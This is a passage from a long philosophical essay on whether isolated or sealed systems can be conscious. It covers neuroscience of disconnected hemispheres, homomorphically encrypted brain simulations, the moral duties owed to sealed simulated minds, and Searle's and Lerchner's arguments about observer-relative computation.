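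Nobody can wake an island and ask what it experienced, as they can with a dreamer. Some tests find consciousness in patients who can't move. About 15% of patients who show no outward sign of consciousness after a serious brain injury can change their brain activity when someone tells them to. These tests wouldn't work on an island, because it can't hear the instruction. But the lack of a report isn't evidence that an island feels nothing. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, point out that people experience their dreams whether or not anyone wakes them to ask.

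Researchers therefore look for signs of consciousness inside the brain. In one method, they send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and use EEG to record how the activity spreads. The *perturbational complexity index* measures how complex the response is. In Chalmers's terms, the pulse is an input at a boundary inside the skull, and the index measures something like the sensitivity he regards as a sign of a mind.

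Cecconi, Laureys and Annen, in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, object that researchers set the index's threshold for consciousness by studying people who could report their experiences or show them in behaviour. An island can do neither, so nobody can check whether the same threshold applies to it. Bayne and colleagues partly answer this by noting that the index also gives the right results for dreaming and for people under the anaesthetic ketamine, who are disconnected at the time but describe vivid experiences afterwards. This shows that the index can work for a disconnected brain, but trusting it for a brain that can never be reconnected is a further step.

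*Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit* (Fecchio, Schreier and Cambareri, 2026) describes a patient with a recent brain injury who seemed to be in a vegetative state on several other tests, but whose brain's response to magnetic pulses suggested consciousness.

### Networks in a disconnected hemisphere

The best-studied candidate for an island is a human brain hemisphere that surgeons have disconnected, as they sometimes do to treat severe epilepsy. In this operation, called a hemispherotomy, they cut a damaged hemisphere's connections to the rest of the brain to stop seizures from spreading, but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. Split-brain surgery is less drastic because it cuts the connections between the hemispheres but leaves both connected to the body. After a hemispherotomy, the other hemisphere supports an ordinary conscious life. One boy in the first study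 below attended a typical high school and knew three languages.

In that study, *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (2020), Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues scanned two boys about three years after surgery. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect measure of brain activity. Despite low blood flow, areas of the isolated hemisphere still became more and less active together in the usual networks. A computer program then compared each hemisphere with scans of 26 minimally conscious patients and 19 unresponsive ones. The isolated hemispheres resembled the minimally conscious patients less than the healthy hemispheres did. This evidence is weak because there were only two boys and the program had no category for normal consciousness, where the healthy hemispheres belonged.

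Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, scanned 26 patients and 24 healthy people. They were interested in the default-mode network, a set of brain areas that becomes more active when people remember, plan or daydream. If an isolated hemisphere were conscious, its experience might resemble daydreaming. Many of the isolated hemispheres had too much damage in the relevant areas, so only eight could be included in this part of the analysis.

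In those eight, activity at the back of the network still rose and fell with activity at the front, and this correlation did not differ significantly in strength from that in healthy people. Activity in the two hemispheres was not significantly correlated. Bauer and colleagues also had scans of two patients from before the operation, when each patient had a single network across both hemispheres. Afterwards, each hemisphere had its own network, although in one patient the link to the front of the isolated hemisphere was missing after five months.

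In healthy hemispheres, some areas outside the network become less active when the network becomes more active. This relation was significantly weaker in the isolated hemispheres. It also weakens in people who lose consciousness through brain injury or anaesthesia. Bauer and colleagues infer that if the isolated hemispheres are conscious at all, their level of consciousness may be lower than in normal waking life.

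They regard activity in the default-mode network as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. The network can persist in deep sleep and under general anaesthesia, so it clearly isn't sufficient. It is doubtful that it's even necessary, because people can have vivid experiences while psychedelic drugs disrupt the network. The study covered eight hemispheres, so it could also have missed moderate differences from healthy brains. But it shows that a large part of the cortex can stay organised long after losing its inputs and outputs.

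### Slow waves in awake children

In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) measured electrical activity instead of blood oxygen, using EEG recordings of ten awake children from before surgery and from 7 to 35 months after it. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large part of one in the other three.

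One of their measures was the strength of slow waves, with fewer than two cycles per second, which are typical of deep sleep. Another was the *spectral exponent*, which describes how quickly the power of brain waves falls as their frequency rises. If P(f) is the power at frequency f, then approximately

P(f) ∝ f^β,

where β is the exponent and is normally negative. With an exponent of −2, doubling the frequency divides the power by four, and with −3 it divides the power by eight. A more negative exponent therefore means that slow activity dominates more. In earlier studies, the exponent distinguished conscious from unconscious people fairly reliably, including people who were dreaming under ketamine.

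In the disconnected cortex of all ten children, slow waves became stronger after surgery and the exponent became more negative (p = 0.0001). The opposite hemisphere showed no significant change in either measure. Colombo and colleagues compared the results with recordings of 44 healthy children, awake and asleep. The connected hemispheres had values typical of wakefulness. The disconnected cortex had values between those of the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep, in which dreams are less common. So part of each child's brain seemed to be in something like deep sleep while the child was awake.

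Activity in the disconnected cortex differed from ordinary sleep. Its slow waves were smaller and longer than those of sleeping children, and it had no sleep spindles, which are short bursts of faster waves that depend on the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Activity on that side had also been slightly slower than on the other side before surgery, perhaps because of the disease.

Colombo and colleagues conclude that awareness in the disconnected cortex is probably absent or reduced. The evidence supports this, but not conclusively. In one large survey, people reported no experience in about 70% of cases in the deepest stage of non-REM sleep, and some experience in the rest. People with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, are conscious despite strong slow waves. Scalp electrodes can also miss a small area with a more wakeful pattern. Massimini, the study's senior author, says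 in Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?* that slow waves are "not watertight" as a sign of unconsciousness.

The fMRI and EEG results are compatible, since the brain's networks persist in deep sleep too. But the EEG results give a better reason to doubt that the hemisphere is conscious, because they distinguish sleep from waking and the presence of the networks doesn't.

### What the missing brainstem does to the result

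The operation disconnects the hemisphere from the brainstem and thalamus, which normally keep the cortex awake, so we can't conclude that it fell asleep because it lost its senses and muscles. The other hemisphere lost its connections to the disconnected one but kept those to the deeper structures, and its activity didn't slow significantly. Colombo and colleagues therefore attribute the slow waves mainly to the loss of input from below the cortex. Patients with severe Guillain–Barré syndrome lose much of their contact with the world but keep their brainstems, and their EEG can look awake.

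Bayne and colleagues distinguish two ways in which the deeper structures might be necessary for consciousness. These structures might cause the cortex to become conscious as lightning causes a forest fire. Something else could then do the same job, just as a cigarette could start the fire, so artificial stimulation might wake an isolated hemisphere. Or the structures' activity might be part of consciousness itself, in which case an isolated hemisphere couldn't be conscious, but an isolated whole brain still might be.

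A whole brain would therefore be a better test of whether consciousness needs the outside world. Bayne and colleagues discuss a 2019 experiment in which researchers removed the brains of pigs up to four hours after death and pumped a preservative solution through them for several hours. Many cell functions returned, as did some spontaneous activity at the connections between neurons. The researchers saw no brain-wide activity, but the solution contained a substance that suppresses neural activity, so the experiment couldn't show whether brain-wide activity was possible.

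Brain organoids are small structures that scientists grow from human stem cells. By 2020, some had produced electrical waves that shared some features with those of premature babies. Unlike a disconnected hemisphere, an organoid has never been part of a person. If one became conscious, it would show that consciousness does not require contact with the world, past or present. But an organoid's activity might differ so much from an adult brain's that existing measures of consciousness could give false positives or false negatives.

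### What theories of consciousness predict

Integrated information theory implies that islands of awareness are possible. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) start from properties that they believe every experience has, such as unity. They argue that a physical system needs causal power over itself to have these properties. To measure how unified this power is, they look for the division of the system that changes the power least. The size of that change, φ, is zero if the system is just a collection of independent parts.

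The row of three cells described earlier forms a whole that is more than three separate cells, because any way of dividing it cuts at least one cell's influence on another. The row's lack of input doesn't matter, because the theory treats everything outside a system as a fixed background. On this theory, an isolated hemisphere would likewise be conscious to the degree that its parts formed such a whole. Slow waves probably make it less conscious, because they involve short silences during which neurons can't interact in complex ways.

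Sensorimotor theories connect experience much more closely with action. On these theories, seeing a cup involves knowing how the view would change if one moved. In the strongest versions, the body and the environment are part of the physical basis of experience, not just causes of it, so islands of awareness are impossible. Bayne and colleagues note that finding one would challenge such theories.

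Dreams are already some evidence against sensorimotor theories, since a dreamer isn't interacting with the things in the dream. A sensorimotor theorist can reply that the dreamer learned how to interact with things while awake. This weaker view requires past but not present contact with the world, so a disconnected hemisphere could be conscious but an organoid could not. It doesn't clearly rule out consciousness in the copied brain, whose memories and wiring come from a person who had such contact.

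In the Scientific American article, Bayne says he is tempted by the idea that a complete island could exist. He adds that many researchers think consciousness evolved to help moving organisms deal with their surroundings, which suggests a deep connection with input and behaviour. But an account of why consciousness evolved doesn't show that it stops when it can't serve that purpose, just as legs, which evolved for moving around, don't disappear when people lie in bed.

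Most other theories place the basis of consciousness entirely within the brain. According to global workspace theory, for instance, information becomes conscious when activity suddenly spreads through a network that makes the information available to many parts of the brain. An island would need such a network, or something that worked the same way, but not eyes or muscles.

### From brains to computers

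Even a clear case of an island of awareness in a brain wouldn't show that a sealed computer could be conscious. Under integrated information theory, such an island is possible, but a sealed ordinary computer wouldn't be conscious. Tononi and Koch hold that a digital computer would experience next to nothing even if it simulated a human brain faithfully. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) explains that an ordinary computer would probably break up into many small parts without much causal structure, whatever program it ran. An artificial brain made of silicon could be conscious if its physical parts affected one another much as neurons do. Sealing the computer makes no difference to the theory's conclusion, which would also apply to an ordinary computer with cameras and a loudspeaker.

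*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* argues that calling something a simulation isn't enough to show that it lacks consciousness. A critic has to identify a structure that consciousness requires and the simulation lacks. Integrated information theory identifies one, so the disagreement is about whether consciousness depends on the causal structure of the hardware or of the computation. Recordings of isolated brains can't easily settle this, because a brain has no separate layer of software.

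Evidence that isolated hemispheres are unconscious wouldn't apply to the sealed box either. The builders copied a whole brain, including the brainstem, so the simulated cortex need not fall into slow waves. They could even calculate the simulated neurons' EEG and find that its spectral exponent matched that of a waking person. But any accurate simulation of a waking brain would produce this match, whether or not the simulation was conscious.

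The patients are more relevant to the claim that computationalists themselves must reject sealed minds. Suppose that computationalism is true, and that someone with severe Guillain–Barré syndrome was vividly conscious while completely paralysed. The argument's fourth premise then implies that this person's brain was carrying out a definite computation, although it controlled no muscles and received very little from the senses. A critic can answer that a few sensory nerves still worked, or that the patient later recovered. But those nerves might have carried only a faint, steady signal, and another patient in the same condition might have died before recovering. It is hard to see why a few working nerves or a later recovery should determine whether the brain was computing anything at the time.

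## Encrypted and sealed computations, and whether they matter morally

Magnetic pulses can reveal signs of consciousness in a patient who can't move or speak, but someone could hide a simulated mind from even this kind of test by encrypting the simulation. Anyone could still read every memory cell in the computer, but the contents would look like random numbers.

### Computing on data that nobody can read

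Most encrypted data is useless until somebody decrypts it. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on the data while it stays encrypted. RSA, a common encryption method, already allows this for multiplication. A toy version has the numbers 33 and 3 as its public key. To encrypt a number, one cubes it and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 3 becomes 27. A computer that has never seen the 2 or the 3 can multiply their encrypted versions:

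8 × 27 = 216 = 6 × 33 + 18.

The remainder is 18. The owner of the data, whose private key is 7, raises 18 to the seventh power and divides by 33. The remainder is 6, which is the product of 2 and 3. The method works because 2³ × 3³ = (2 × 3)³. Anyone could break this version by trying every number up to 33, so real keys have hundreds of digits.

Addition doesn't work. The sum of 8 and 27 is 35, which leaves a remainder of 2, and 2 decrypts to 29 instead of 5. A *fully* homomorphic scheme handles both addition and multiplication. As the mailing-list post *Fully Homomorphic Encryption* points out, these two operations in the right order can reproduce any logic circuit. With 1 for true and 0 for false, for example, "x and y" is xy, and "not x" is 1 − x. According to American Scientist's *Alice and Bob in Cipherspace*, people regarded such schemes as a fantasy for many years, until Craig Gentry,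 then a graduate student at Stanford, discovered one in 2009.

Gentry (2010) compares computing on encrypted data to a jewellery shop whose owner, Alice, wants workers to make rings from her gold and diamonds without being able to steal them. She locks the materials in boxes with built-in gloves, so the workers can assemble a ring but can't take it out. The comparison is imperfect because the workers can see what they are making.

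In secure schemes of this kind, each encrypted bit contains a small random error, which grows as the computer adds and multiplies until decryption would fail. Gentry's solution was to have the computer regularly run the decryption procedure on the encrypted data, using an encrypted copy of the private key. The result is still encrypted, but its error is small again. This takes a lot of extra work, and *Representation biases* (2025) describes computing on encrypted data as too slow for many practical uses.

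The same paper mentions that each step of the encrypted computation produces something that decrypts to the corresponding step of the original. This is important for the question of minds because encryption preserves, in disguised form, the intermediate steps that a compiler may replace.

### A brain with its key in another galaxy

Suppose somebody encrypts a simulation of a person's brain and hides the only copy of the private key in another galaxy. To everyone in this galaxy, the simulation would look like gibberish being reshuffled. In his 2014 talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked whether it would still produce that person's consciousness. He credits the thought experiment to his former student Andy Drucker.

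Causal accounts of implementation seem to imply that the encrypted simulation still carries out the original computation. In Wolpert and Korbel's terms, each state of the abstract machine corresponds to the set of encrypted memories that decrypt to it. Whichever of these memories the computer starts with, its next memory decrypts to the machine's next state. If the scheme encrypts each bit separately, every bit can also have its own region, as Chalmers requires. The mapping is short, since it consists of the key and the decryption procedure, and one can write it down before the run, whereas with Putnam's rock somebody has to work out the whole run first.

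Encryption removes one of the difficulties about unused instructions. A computer can't read an encrypted bit, so it can't use the bit to choose between two sets of instructions. It has to follow both sets and combine their results, a and b, for instance as xa + (1 − x)b, which equals a if the bit x is 1 and b if it is 0. An encrypted version of Bishop's robot would carry out its instructions for green at every step, even while looking at a red square, so those instructions would no longer be unused.

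A critic could object that the relevant states exist only for someone with the key. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* distinguishes implementing a computation from intrinsically realising it, which requires that the states be real, causally effective distinctions in the system and not groups in an observer's code. It isn't clear whether the encrypted brain meets this standard. Replacing an encrypted 1 with an encrypted 0 has the right effect on the rest of the computation, which suggests that the distinction is real. But no part of the hardware responds to all encrypted 1s in the same way. Two encrypted 1s can differ from each other as much as either differs from an encrypted 0, and so can the numbers the computer calculates from them.

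Aaronson explores a different reason for doubt, without claiming to believe it. Perhaps a conscious system must constantly and irreversibly amplify microscopic fluctuations into large-scale records. If so, an encrypted brain might be unable to be conscious without leaking information, because nothing guarantees that the fluctuations would be encrypted too. But this view also excludes ordinary digital computers, because their behaviour can be predicted from a digital description that treats quantum effects as noise. It would therefore rule out a mind in a digital simulation that talked to people all day, as well as one in the sealed box.

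### Torture that runs backwards

A reversible computer could simulate an hour of torture and then undo every step, returning to its starting state. Aaronson asks whether the simulated brain would have the same experiences again during the reverse run, or different ones because time was reversed. He also asks whether there would be any experience at all, since the whole procedure changes nothing. On the view he explores, a perfectly reversible simulation isn't conscious. He adds that it is hard to say what it means to kill or torture such a simulation if one can always "untorture" it.

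The lack of any overall change is a poor reason to deny that the torture happened, just as it is a poor reason to deny that a reversible machine performed additions it later undid. A commenter on the blog Practical Ethics says that inflicting a day of extreme misery on someone would still be horrifically wrong if the torturer then gave them a pill that made them forget it. Reversing a simulation removes the memory and any lasting damage more thoroughly than a pill could, but only after the hour of pain has happened.

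Reversal could even make things worse. Thirty minutes before the end of the reverse run, the simulated brain is in the same state as it was thirty minutes into the forward run, with the same memories. If going through these states in the opposite order also hurts, the victim suffers for two hours instead of one. The victim could not remember this afterward, because the final state has no record of either run.

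A commenter on Aaronson's talk says that running a torture simulation reversibly would be no worse than writing down its starting conditions. But the commenter also thinks that simulated people having a conversation on such a machine would experience it as ordinary people do. If so, they would presumably also feel torture as ordinary people do, and writing down the starting conditions wouldn't cause that.

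Aaronson's own view has another problem. He admits that whether a system was conscious could depend on whether anything reverses its effects billions of years later. He also accepts that if somebody could reverse everything physical in the Earth's vicinity, real atrocities would never have happened. He finds no independent argument for the view convincing. He recommends it because it would resolve so many puzzles, though it does so mostly by denying that the puzzling cases involve minds.

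### Taylor's argument

Jessica Taylor (2025) argues in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* that an encrypted mind would probably be conscious even if nobody had the key. The argument starts with three sets: P, the possible physical states of the universe; M, the possible states of all the minds in it; and R, the possible states of reality as a whole. R may include more than physics does, for example if the universe is a simulation on an outside computer. Each state of reality *r* determines a physical state f(r) and a mental state g(r).

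Taylor then assumes that a given physical state always goes with the same mental state. So there is a function h from physical states to mental states, such that

h(f(r)) = g(r)

for every *r*. Nothing guarantees that h is easy to calculate. Taylor also assumes that a digital computer running the right program can be conscious, and that secure fully homomorphic encryption is possible, even against quantum computers. The second of these assumptions is unproven but widely believed.

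The next steps concern the key, which starts next to the computer. Taylor compares encryption to an extra layer of software between a program and the hardware. Suppose a company employs simulated workers, encrypts them, and decrypts their finished work, which might even include papers about consciousness. Taylor doubts that the company could get this work without anyone having experienced anything.

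If encryption with the key nearby makes no difference, moving the key one centimetre away shouldn't either. Repeating this step can take the key a light year away. Taylor then supposes that somebody destroys the key. An event a light year away can't affect the computer at once, so the computer's consciousness shouldn't change. It would also be strange if consciousness stopped when the key was destroyed and started again when somebody guessed it.

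Arguments that rely on many tiny steps can mislead, since removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else. But a computationalist has a simpler reason to ignore where the private key is, because the computer never uses it. The computer needs only the public key and, to reduce errors, an encrypted copy of the private one. So the crucial step is the first, in which the computation is encrypted and the key is nearby.

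Taylor then draws a surprising conclusion. The encrypted mind knows what it is experiencing, but an outsider who knew the entire present physical state of the universe couldn't efficiently work it out. "Efficiently" means that the number of steps doesn't grow much faster than the length of the key. With a 128-bit key, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years. Taylor thinks that this leaves three options:

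- Nobody could efficiently calculate g, the function from reality to minds, even with complete knowledge of reality and all of its computing power. Taylor describes this as mind exceeding reality.
- Reality has enough computing power to calculate g efficiently, but physics doesn't. For example, the universe might run on something more powerful than a quantum computer.
- Physical computing power is enough, but only with information that physics leaves out, such as high-level facts about which computations are taking place.

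Taylor finds the first option the least intuitive, because experience then seems to require an extra computation that has nowhere to happen. The other two options imply that strict physicalism, the view that reality contains nothing beyond physics, is false.

J Bostock, who commented on Taylor's post, finds the first option the most intuitive and sees no reason why someone who knew the physical state of a brain should be able to compute its contents efficiently. Bostock also suggests that an observer might find the mind's causal structure in the encrypted data as easily as in ordinary data. Taylor answers that secure encryption presumably makes this search intractable. Another commenter, Adele Lopez, thinks consciousness is a distraction, because a simulated robot with sensors and simple logic also "knows" facts about its simulated surroundings, and encrypting it raises the same puzzle.

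Lopez's robot makes it easier to see what is wrong with the trilemma. The computer's physical state fixes what the robot knows, because the computer still has the public key, which mathematically determines the private key, even though working out the private key would take too long. Similarly, a very large number may have exactly two prime factors that nobody can find, and nobody concludes that the factors are something over and above the number. Physicalists say that the physical facts settle everything else, and this can be true even if nobody can do the calculation quickly. The robot's knowledge also requires no extra computation. The computer efficiently calculates each encrypted state from the one before, and only an outsider who wants to decrypt the states has more work to do. So one can accept that the encrypted mind is conscious without choosing any of Taylor's three options as a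 revision of physicalism.

### One file that decrypts to two minds

Wegloop and Vach (2020), in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, use encryption to reach the opposite conclusion. In their simple scheme, which they say is not necessarily secure, the key is a prime number, and one decrypts a number by dividing it by the key and keeping the remainder. They choose numbers that decrypt to a bit with either of two keys:

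| Encrypted number | With key 3 | With key 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 |

The numbers 10 and 16 decrypt to 1 and 1 with key 3, and to 0 and 1 with key 5. Their product, 160, decrypts to 1 with key 3 and to 0 with key 5. Both results are correct, because "1 and 1" is 1 and "0 and 1" is 0. Wegloop and Vach show that suitable numbers exist for any two prime keys. A single encrypted file can therefore contain two videos, one of somebody asking "What is your name?" and one of a cat playing with yarn.

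Suppose that an encrypted simulation of a person processes this file. The argument goes as follows:

1. Assume that a program that always responds as a person would has the same experiences as that person.
2. If someone encrypts the question with the first key, runs the simulation and decrypts the result with the same key, the whole procedure responds as the person would to the question. So it involves the experience of hearing the question.
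3. By the same reasoning, doing this with the cat video and the second key involves the experience of watching a cat.
4. But the simulation processes the same file in the same way both times, so the experience should be the same.
5. Hearing the question and watching a cat are different experiences, so the assumption is false.

One could reply that encrypting the file contributes to the experience. Wegloop and Vach answer that the same file might have come from a random number generator, and that it would then be completely unclear which origin produced the right experience.

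The first step makes an assumption about behaviour, so the argument counts only against computationalists who think that inputs and outputs are enough to associate an algorithm with an experience. Wegloop and Vach acknowledge that there may be other reasons to do so, which means their title overstates what they prove.

The fourth step also leaves out the possibility that both experiences occur each time. The simulation runs two independent computations at once. Replacing 10 with 15, for example, changes the bit for key 3 but not the bit for key 5. Chalmers already allowed that one computer running two suitable programs might have two minds, and here the two programs use the same numbers.

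Wegloop and Vach consider this reply but fear that it proves too much. If a process has every experience that someone could interpret it as simulating, then so does a shaking box of sand. They calculate that with enough grains, one could soon find a set whose positions match any chosen input at the start and the corresponding output later. But like Putnam's mapping for the rock, this matches only one run, whereas the encrypted simulation would respond correctly to every input under both keys. Most other keys don't work. Key 7, for example, turns 6 into 6, which isn't a bit. So there is a good case that the encrypted simulation contains two minds, but not that the sand contains any.

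### Mattering to outsiders and mattering to whoever is inside

The final claim in the argument against sealed minds is that a process without outside effects cannot matter. This is nearly true if mattering means having value for outsiders. A sealed simulation can't cure a disease or keep anyone outside company, and if nobody has the key to an encrypted one, it produces only heat and meaningless numbers.

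But things can also matter to whoever they happen to. Suppose the only survivor of a shipwreck spends a week in agony on a remote island and dies, and the sea washes away every trace. That week was terrible for the survivor, even though it affected no one else.

To have a duty to someone, we must be able to affect them, but they needn't be able to affect anything in return. People living 500 years from now can't affect anyone alive today, yet it would be wrong to bury leaking waste where it will poison them. The builders of a sealed box can affect anyone inside, at least by deciding whether to start the computation.

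Chalmers defends a view on which a being's effects on the outside world are irrelevant to its moral status. In *Reality+* (2022), he argues that a being must have the capacity for consciousness to have moral status, and that every conscious being has at least some moral status. He imagines a runaway trolley that will kill one conscious human unless the driver diverts it towards five "zombies", which are like people except that they have no experiences. Most people he polled chose to divert it. Intuitions are less clear when the choice is between one conscious chicken and a whole planet of zombies, and Chalmers's own intuition wavers.

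The philosopher Peter Singer sets a stricter standard, by which only beings that can suffer or enjoy things count morally. Chalmers objects by imagining a conscious being he calls a Vulcan, which has thoughts, perceptions and goals but never feels pleasure, pain or any emotion. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour on the way to work. A sealed simulation of someone in pain would count by either standard if the simulation is conscious, but a sealed Vulcan would count only by Chalmers's.

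A sealed computer might matter morally even if no computer can be conscious. The Practical Ethics post describes a hypothetical computer that has beliefs, desires and a sense of itself but feels nothing, and suggests that putting it in a situation it dislikes would still be bad. One commenter replies that disliking something requires feelings.

Other people think that relationships with others or with the real world matter. Wegloop and Vach point out that love is less meaningful if one's partner only appears to have feelings. By this standard, a person in a sealed computation whose friends all only appeared to be conscious would have a worse life than they realised. But such views are more convincing about what makes a life good than about what makes pain bad, since a burn from a simulated stove would hurt just as much as one from a real stove.

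Someone could make the stronger claim that a being with no relations to others has no moral status at all. But a sealed person still has at least one relation, to the maker who controls what happens to them. The claim might excuse strangers who have never heard of the box, but it doesn't excuse the maker.

A critic could also say that simulated people count for less because they don't live in the top-level universe. In *Reality+*, Chalmers answers by supposing that we ourselves are in a simulation. It would then seem wrong for our simulators to kill five of us to save one of them, and he concludes that we shouldn't kill five simulated people to save one ordinary human. This argument depends on his view that a perfect simulation of a human brain has the same kind of consciousness as the original, but not on whether the simulated people can communicate with anyone outside the simulation.

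### What the maker of a sealed sufferer owes

Suppose someone copies the brain of a patient in severe pain, encrypts the copy, and destroys the private key. They plan to simulate one day of the patient's life, which will take almost three years because encryption makes the simulation a thousand times slower. Nobody will ever get evidence from the run that the copy suffered.

Before starting the simulation, the maker knows whose brain it is and that the patient was in pain, which a stranger who found the box would not know. But the maker doesn't know whether a simulation can feel anything. An unencrypted trial run wouldn't settle this, because the copy would complain whether or not it was conscious. If it was conscious, the trial would also cause the suffering the maker wanted to avoid.

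An experimenter might try to justify a risk of suffering by what others could learn from the results. In *Reality+*, Chalmers imagines an intelligence agency that simulates torture to study how people react. He thinks this would be horrific if the simulated people were conscious, but the agency would at least learn something. No one can learn anything from the sealed run, so its lack of outside effects, which was supposed to show that the simulation can't matter, makes it harder to justify. Even a small chance that the copy would suffer is therefore a decisive reason not to start it.

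Wegloop and Vach believe that a simulation can't reproduce a particular person's experiences, but they still recommend caution. Their argument doesn't rule out that the simulation has unknown experiences of its own. They also warn that when people benefit from an action, they readily conclude that it causes no suffering, as the widespread mistreatment of animals shows.

A maker who goes ahead anyway should at least provide relief inside the simulation, such as painkillers or a button the copy can press to end the run. Neither requires sending any information out of the simulation.

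*While the copy runs*, its maker can't see the pain but may still be able to reduce it. Homomorphic encryption hides the data but not the program, so the maker can know which memory cells represent the neurons that signal pain. Anyone with the public key can also encrypt new values. In Wegloop and Vach's toy scheme, 15 decrypts to 0 with either key, so multiplying any encrypted bit by 15 turns it into an encrypted 0. By doing something similar to the right cells, the maker could stop the pain signals without reading them. Nobody could confirm that this had worked, but doctors also give painkillers to patients who can't say whether the drugs help. If the maker can do this, being unable to observe the copy doesn't excuse leaving it in pain.

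The slow pace also gives the maker time to reconsider. After 100 days, only 2.4 hours have passed for the copy, so stopping then would spare it nine tenths of the day.

When stopping the simulation, the maker has to choose between pausing it, deleting it and running it backwards. Running it backwards would be a poor way to make amends, because it wouldn't undo the earlier pain and might repeat it. Deletion would end the pain, but if the copy has the same moral status as the patient, it would also end a life without the copy's consent, which the maker can't ask for because they destroyed the key.

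Pausing the copy stops its pain as quickly as deletion would, since nothing happens to the copy between steps, and it keeps the copy's state in storage. The maker could then turn off the pain signals before deciding whether to continue. Someone who cares only about avoiding suffering may see little reason to prefer this to deletion. For anyone who thinks the copy also has an interest in living, pausing is better, although a permanent pause would deprive the copy of as much life as deletion would.

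## Where a mind's program comes from

Copying a patient's brain into a computer would produce a program that nobody wrote. With an ordinary program, a programmer chooses the instructions, engineers decide that a high voltage counts as 1 and a low one as 0, and users read the result as a price or a letter. If a mind is also a program, we can ask who wrote it and who reads it. Some critics of computationalism think there is no good answer because, in their view, computation requires somebody who already has a mind.

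### The wall that runs WordStar

Searle had argued in 1980 that running a program can't by itself give symbols a meaning. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), he went further and argued that physical objects don't even contain symbols until somebody treats parts of them as symbols. He said the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word-processing program, because some pattern of molecular movements in it had the same form as the program. He added that a big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs.

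Searle thought a better definition of computation, one that required causal relations among a program's states, could probably exclude the wall, and he didn't think his argument depended much on that example. His deeper point was that whether something is a computer depends on how people treat it. A carburettor can be brass or steel, but it has to have certain physical effects, so nobody can make one out of pigeons. A computer can be made of anything that someone can treat as 0s and 1s. Searle compared this to a chair: explorers could find a rock shaped like one, but it functions as a chair only for people who use it as one.

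A computer's user interprets what its physical states mean. For the brain, Searle asks, "And who is the user?" A common answer is that the user's job can be divided into simpler and simpler ones. A computer can calculate six times eight by adding sixes, add by working on binary digits, and work on the digits by flipping switches. Each level needs a less intelligent user than the one above, and the switches need none. Searle replies that nothing about a switch makes its two positions a 0 and a 1, so the lowest level needs an interpreter as much as the highest does.

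Searle is right about the names "0" and "1", but computationalists may not need them. He allows that researchers could discover a pattern of events in his brain that matched the running of vi, a text editor. He denies only that the pattern would be a computation before somebody interpreted it. A computationalist can stop calling the pattern a computation and still say that the mind depends on it, provided that the pattern includes what the brain would have done in other circumstances.

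Searle also thinks that such a pattern explains nothing by itself. People say that pressing a key had a certain effect because the computer was running vi rather than another editor. In his view, this explains the effect because it refers indirectly to the programmers, who set the machine up to behave that way. Nobody set up the brain, so he thinks calling its pattern a program adds nothing to the physiological explanation. But a pattern can matter without having causal powers of its own. An arch stands because of how its stones lean on one another, although the arrangement exerts no force beyond that of the stones.

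### Lerchner's mapmaker

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, develops the idea into an argument about what must come first. Lerchner is a researcher at Google DeepMind. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. At the scale of brains and chips, the physical world varies continuously and contains no symbols.
2. A computation needs a finite set of symbols, so someone has to decide which physical conditions count as the same symbol.
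3. This decision requires concepts for the symbols to stand for.
4. Concepts come from experience. To form the concept of red, one must have experienced red several times and picked out what the experiences had in common.
5. So only a being that already has experiences can make a physical process count as a computation. Lerchner calls this being the *mapmaker*.
6. So experience comes before computation and can't result from it.

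Lerchner accepts that a transistor can settle at 5 volts on its own. The mapmaker treats all the slightly different conditions near 5 volts as a single symbol, "1". Depending on the mapmaker's key, the same series of voltages could be a melody, the melody played backwards or a list of share prices. Lerchner allows that an artificial system might be conscious, but because of its physical makeup and not its program.

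Step 6 doesn't follow from the order of events alone. An embryo conceived in a laboratory depends on a conscious embryologist, yet it can grow into a conscious person. Similarly, engineers could be the mapmakers for a computer that then had a mind of its own. Lerchner can answer that a computation partly consists in being interpreted, so the mapmaker is more than an early cause. He can add that a mind could hardly consist in somebody else's interpretation. But then the argument depends on Searle's claim that computation is relative to an observer.

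### Naming states and dividing them

Chalmers rejects that claim, since his conditions on implementation are about how a system's parts would affect one another, whoever is looking.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* makes a similar reply to Lerchner by separating two things a mapmaker might do. One is to name a state, as when engineers call 5 volts "1". A name can't be empirically wrong, since changing it changes no prediction. The other is to divide a system into states and parts, which an experiment can show to be wrong. Suppose someone treats everything from 0 to 4 volts as one state, but the next transistor switches at 2.5 volts. This division implies that 1 volt and 3 volts have the same effect on the transistor, when in fact only one of them switches it on.

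The melody example has the same weakness as Putnam's rock, because it involves only one series of voltages. When two descriptions fit everything a device could do, as they do for the AND/OR gate, a computationalist can again treat them as two names for one pattern.

Bishop and Nasuto defend Lerchner against this kind of reply. They argue that if two different machines carry out the same computation, it can't be identical to either, so it must be an abstract type, and someone has to identify which machines belong to it. But roundness is also an abstract type, and coins and plates were round before anyone classified them. Bishop and Nasuto's point about boundaries is stronger, because *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* concedes that researchers must choose where a system ends and which interventions to consider. Experiments can count against some of these choices, but they may not always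 narrow them to one.

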